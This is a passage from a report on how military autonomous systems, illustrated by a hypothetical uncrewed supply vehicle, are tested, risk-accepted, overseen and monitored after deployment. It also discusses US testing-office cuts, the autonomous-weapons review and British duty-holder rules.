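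Independent challenge is still the best remedy, though the Nimrod case shows that hiring an outside firm is not enough. The challengers need the raw results, including abandoned and failed runs, and money for their own tests. They should also have the power to delay a decision. A useful first task is to write the opposite case, explaining how the vehicle is most likely to kill someone in its first month, which for the supply vehicle would soon lead them to ask about dust.

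The Ministry of Defence recommends an independent ethics check for large or high-risk AI projects. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees the largest programmes. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, defended the office in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). The armed services have their own testers, but he doubted that the Air Force's test centre had enough influence to get faults fixed.

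Good challengers for learned software are hard to find. Outsiders are easily reassured if they know little about neural networks, and experts may have worked for the supplier or hope to. A team that includes a machine learning specialist from another programme and a sergeant from a transport unit would help.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

However good the case, some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it. In the United States, that person depends on the hazard's risk rating:

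| Rating | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|
| High | The service's senior acquisition official |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

MIL-STD-882E also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The middle level is changing because the Pentagon announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, according to Military Times (2026).

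The unit a team uses to count risk therefore affects who has to sign for it. The brake failure risk was High when counted for the fleet but Medium when counted per kilometre. The programme manager, who was also responsible for delivering the vehicle on time, could accept a Medium risk without the users' formal agreement. The officials above should check the unit before they look at the rating.

Britain makes commanders known as duty holders responsible for risk to life. A delivery duty holder runs the activity day to day, an operating duty holder sits above them, and a senior duty holder heads the organisation. A duty holder who can't show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must reduce it, stop the activity or refer the decision upwards. One advantage is that the person accepting the risk can also order the vehicles off the road. An American acquisition official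 probably knows more about the design, but may be thousands of kilometres from the soldiers.

British AI projects also need ethical approval, and the Ministry of Defence bases the rating on the risk that would remain if every protective measure worked as intended. A stop device that fails in dust could still lower the vehicle's rating, so a project that should go to a defence-wide committee might stay within its own organisation. When a system moves from developers to operators, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must also understand and accept the risk.

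Some autonomous weapons need a further review under Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Two reviews make sense because a bad idea costs least to stop before anyone builds it, but the evidence on reliability comes later.

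According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress must receive notice within 30 days if the deputy secretary waives the review. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. This requirement doesn't prevent a hasty waiver, but it means someone outside the Pentagon will learn of it.

There is little public evidence of how well the review works. In 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposal had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. It could not establish whether any weapon had been reviewed since.

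### The dispute over speed

During each extra month of testing, soldiers keep using the equipment they already have. Suppose attacks on crewed lorries kill three drivers a year, and one in ten of the supply vehicle's failures would kill someone. After 30,000 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. At that rate, the fleet would fail about 36 times a year and kill three or four people. At the required rate of one in 100,000, it would kill about one person every three years.

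One or two drivers would therefore die during six more months of trials. If the army fielded the vehicle now, it would kill up to about two soldiers over the same period, and perhaps hardly any. On these figures, fielding early looks safer, so nobody can assume that caution saves lives. But the figures hold only if the trials resembled real use. If shelling starts and people lie down on the road, the vehicle could kill many more. The army might avoid much of the choice by using the vehicles now on stretches without people on foot, and testing them elsewhere.

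The Pentagon has openly prioritized speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Military Times reported. Six months earlier, he ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. The Pentagon argued that the cuts removed redundancy, returned the office to the oversight role set out in law and placed more trust in the services. Hegseth expected them to save about $300 million a year.

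The argument is partly persuasive, because the services' own agencies run most of the trials. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown and that scaling it back "might make some sense", although he valued its work.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June, lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

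| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts give 126 as the starting number of posts. In an August letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces that figure to another page of GAO's report. The table may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished.

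The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Some had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with others, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on the table, there were about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards. The supply vehicle would come under land warfare, which had lost about three-quarters of its posts.

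GAO concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Staff reported being assigned more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

The gap is widest on the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though some of the unlisted efforts may be simple or low-risk.

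GAO's evidence is limited. Much of it comes from people whose office had just lost many of its staff, and Military Times noted that the report identified no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find problems. The Pentagon's evidence is even weaker. By May 2026, DOT&E had missed the deadline for a report to Congress on how the reorganisation affected its testing. The August letter said the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts, and that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

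Some of the abolished work may well have been duplication, but that argument is weakest for AI. The office wrote the department's operational testing manual and would presumably have to extend it to generative AI and reinforcement learning. In a war, a commander can accept a known fault and work around it, for instance by keeping soldiers off the road in dust. With fewer independent testers, the commander is less likely to know about the fault.

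Approval rules for counter-drone weapons also changed in 2026. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo from Hegseth dated 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

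Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, since an undefended base may lose people to a drone. But a system that has to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones within seconds faces the same problem as Patriot did in 2003, and under the memo an official who wants another month of tests has to report a risk. The memo would be fairer if approvals also had to list what had not been tested. MIL-STD-882E already treats unfinished software analysis as a risk, so a commander could compare the risk of waiting with the risk of fielding a system before testing is complete.

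The memo also changed the path for legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version drops an earlier line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. This may only be a correction of job titles, but the change is more serious if the fielding review itself has been removed.

### What reopens the decision

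Approval covers one version of a system, in the conditions its safety case describes. The Department of Defense requires the programme manager to define, in a plan for the period after deployment, what will trigger new operational tests. For the supply vehicle, the list might include:

| Change | What the old evidence may no longer cover | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained detector | Anything the detector does, including what it used to do well | All the stored image tests |
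| A new camera | How far away the detector can find people | Images from the new camera, then runs with dummies |
| A new place, such as a snowy road | The appearance of people, and the grip of the tyres | New test images and a braking check |
| A new task, such as towing a trailer | Stopping distances and the hazard area | A new search for hazards |
| A new threat, such as painted patterns | The failure rate when an enemy chooses the encounters | The patterns themselves, shown to both sensors |

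The Ministry of Defence also requires a team to show that performance is still satisfactory after changes to the processor or operating system. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, which is useful because some changes go unreported, such as worn brakes, scratched lenses, and shortcuts that soldiers find and the supervisor doesn't see.

AI tools now write some of the software, so changes may arrive faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, described an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires the same reviews and security tests as for hand-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, such as the supply vehicle's stop device.

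The instruction also requires a record of the AI models and significant data sets that developers used to generate or test the software. If one model generates both a patch and its tests, it may make the same mistake about the braking rule in both, and the patch will then pass. Testers who see from the record that one model produced both can write their own tests.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

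The army could rarely repeat every test after each change, though doing so would be safest. If a full set of live trials takes six weeks and the developer retrains the detector every month, the army will always be using a version that it hasn't finished testing. It could instead accept new versions only every three months, except for urgent fixes.

Listing the conditions for each piece of evidence in the safety case helps narrow the retesting needed after a change. The brake measurements still hold after the detector is retrained, as do the image tests after the brake pads are replaced. The claim that the detector and stop device fail independently needs rechecking after a change to either.

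Stored image tests take little enough effort to repeat in full every time. Testers should compare the old and new versions image by image, because a new weakness may not show in the totals. For example, if the old detector missed 300 of 10,000 people and the new one misses 280, overall recall has risen from 97% to 97.2%. But the new version could have missed 60 people the old one found, while finding 80 others it had missed. If 45 of those 60 are mechanics crouching beside a wheel, the army should repeat the unloading trials before it releases the update.

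After every update, testers should run a short core set of live tests covering dummies in each posture, the stop button and a lost radio link. They can also repeat a tenth of the remaining live tests each time, in rotation, so that all of them are repeated every ten updates. Choosing a tenth at random each time would leave about 35% of them unrepeated after ten updates.

### Watching the fleet and going back

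The army also has to notice unplanned changes. Data drift is a shift in the inputs a model receives in service away from those its developer and testers used. If 5% of the test images contained dust and 20% of the fleet's images do by August, the old recall figure may be too high. Software can measure this drift every day without anyone labelling images.

Drift in the images doesn't prove that the detector is missing more people, and the detector can't log the people it misses. The stop device can record some of these misses by logging each time it brakes for a person the detector had not reported. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would produce about one such record a day across the fleet, or 30 a month, few enough for someone to check the video of each. A month with 45 would happen by chance less than once in 100 months, so it would justify an investigation. The army would learn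 of the problem much sooner than if it waited for collisions.

This method doesn't work when both layers fail, so the army also needs reports from people. If a soldier has to jump out of the vehicle's way in a dust storm, that soldier's report may be the only evidence that the two sensors share a weakness. Reporting has to be quick, and soldiers have to know they won't be punished for standing in the wrong place. Each report should include the software version, load, speed and weather. Reports should go directly to the army, because a supplier has reasons to blame an incident on the user.

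If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry of Defence requires it to be taken out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Obeying that rule could leave a forward base without fuel. The army will find it much easier to stop the fleet if it keeps a few crewed lorries in reserve.

It can also limit the damage by releasing updates gradually. If two vehicles run a new version for a month, they have about 3,000 encounters and should record about three misses. A version ten times worse would produce about 30, which would be easy to notice. One twice as bad would produce about six, which could easily be chance, so a gradual release catches only large faults.

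When an update goes wrong, the Department of Defense wants a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Each vehicle could carry the previous version, so that the supervisor can restore it within minutes instead of waiting for a download over a jammed radio link. But the previous version may not work with a camera installed since then, and it will still have any weakness that the update fixed. If the army retrained the detector because an enemy was painting patterns on walls, restoring the earlier version would make the patterns work again. The safer mode might then be the better choice, with every vehicle limited to 2 metres per second until a corrected version has passed its tests.
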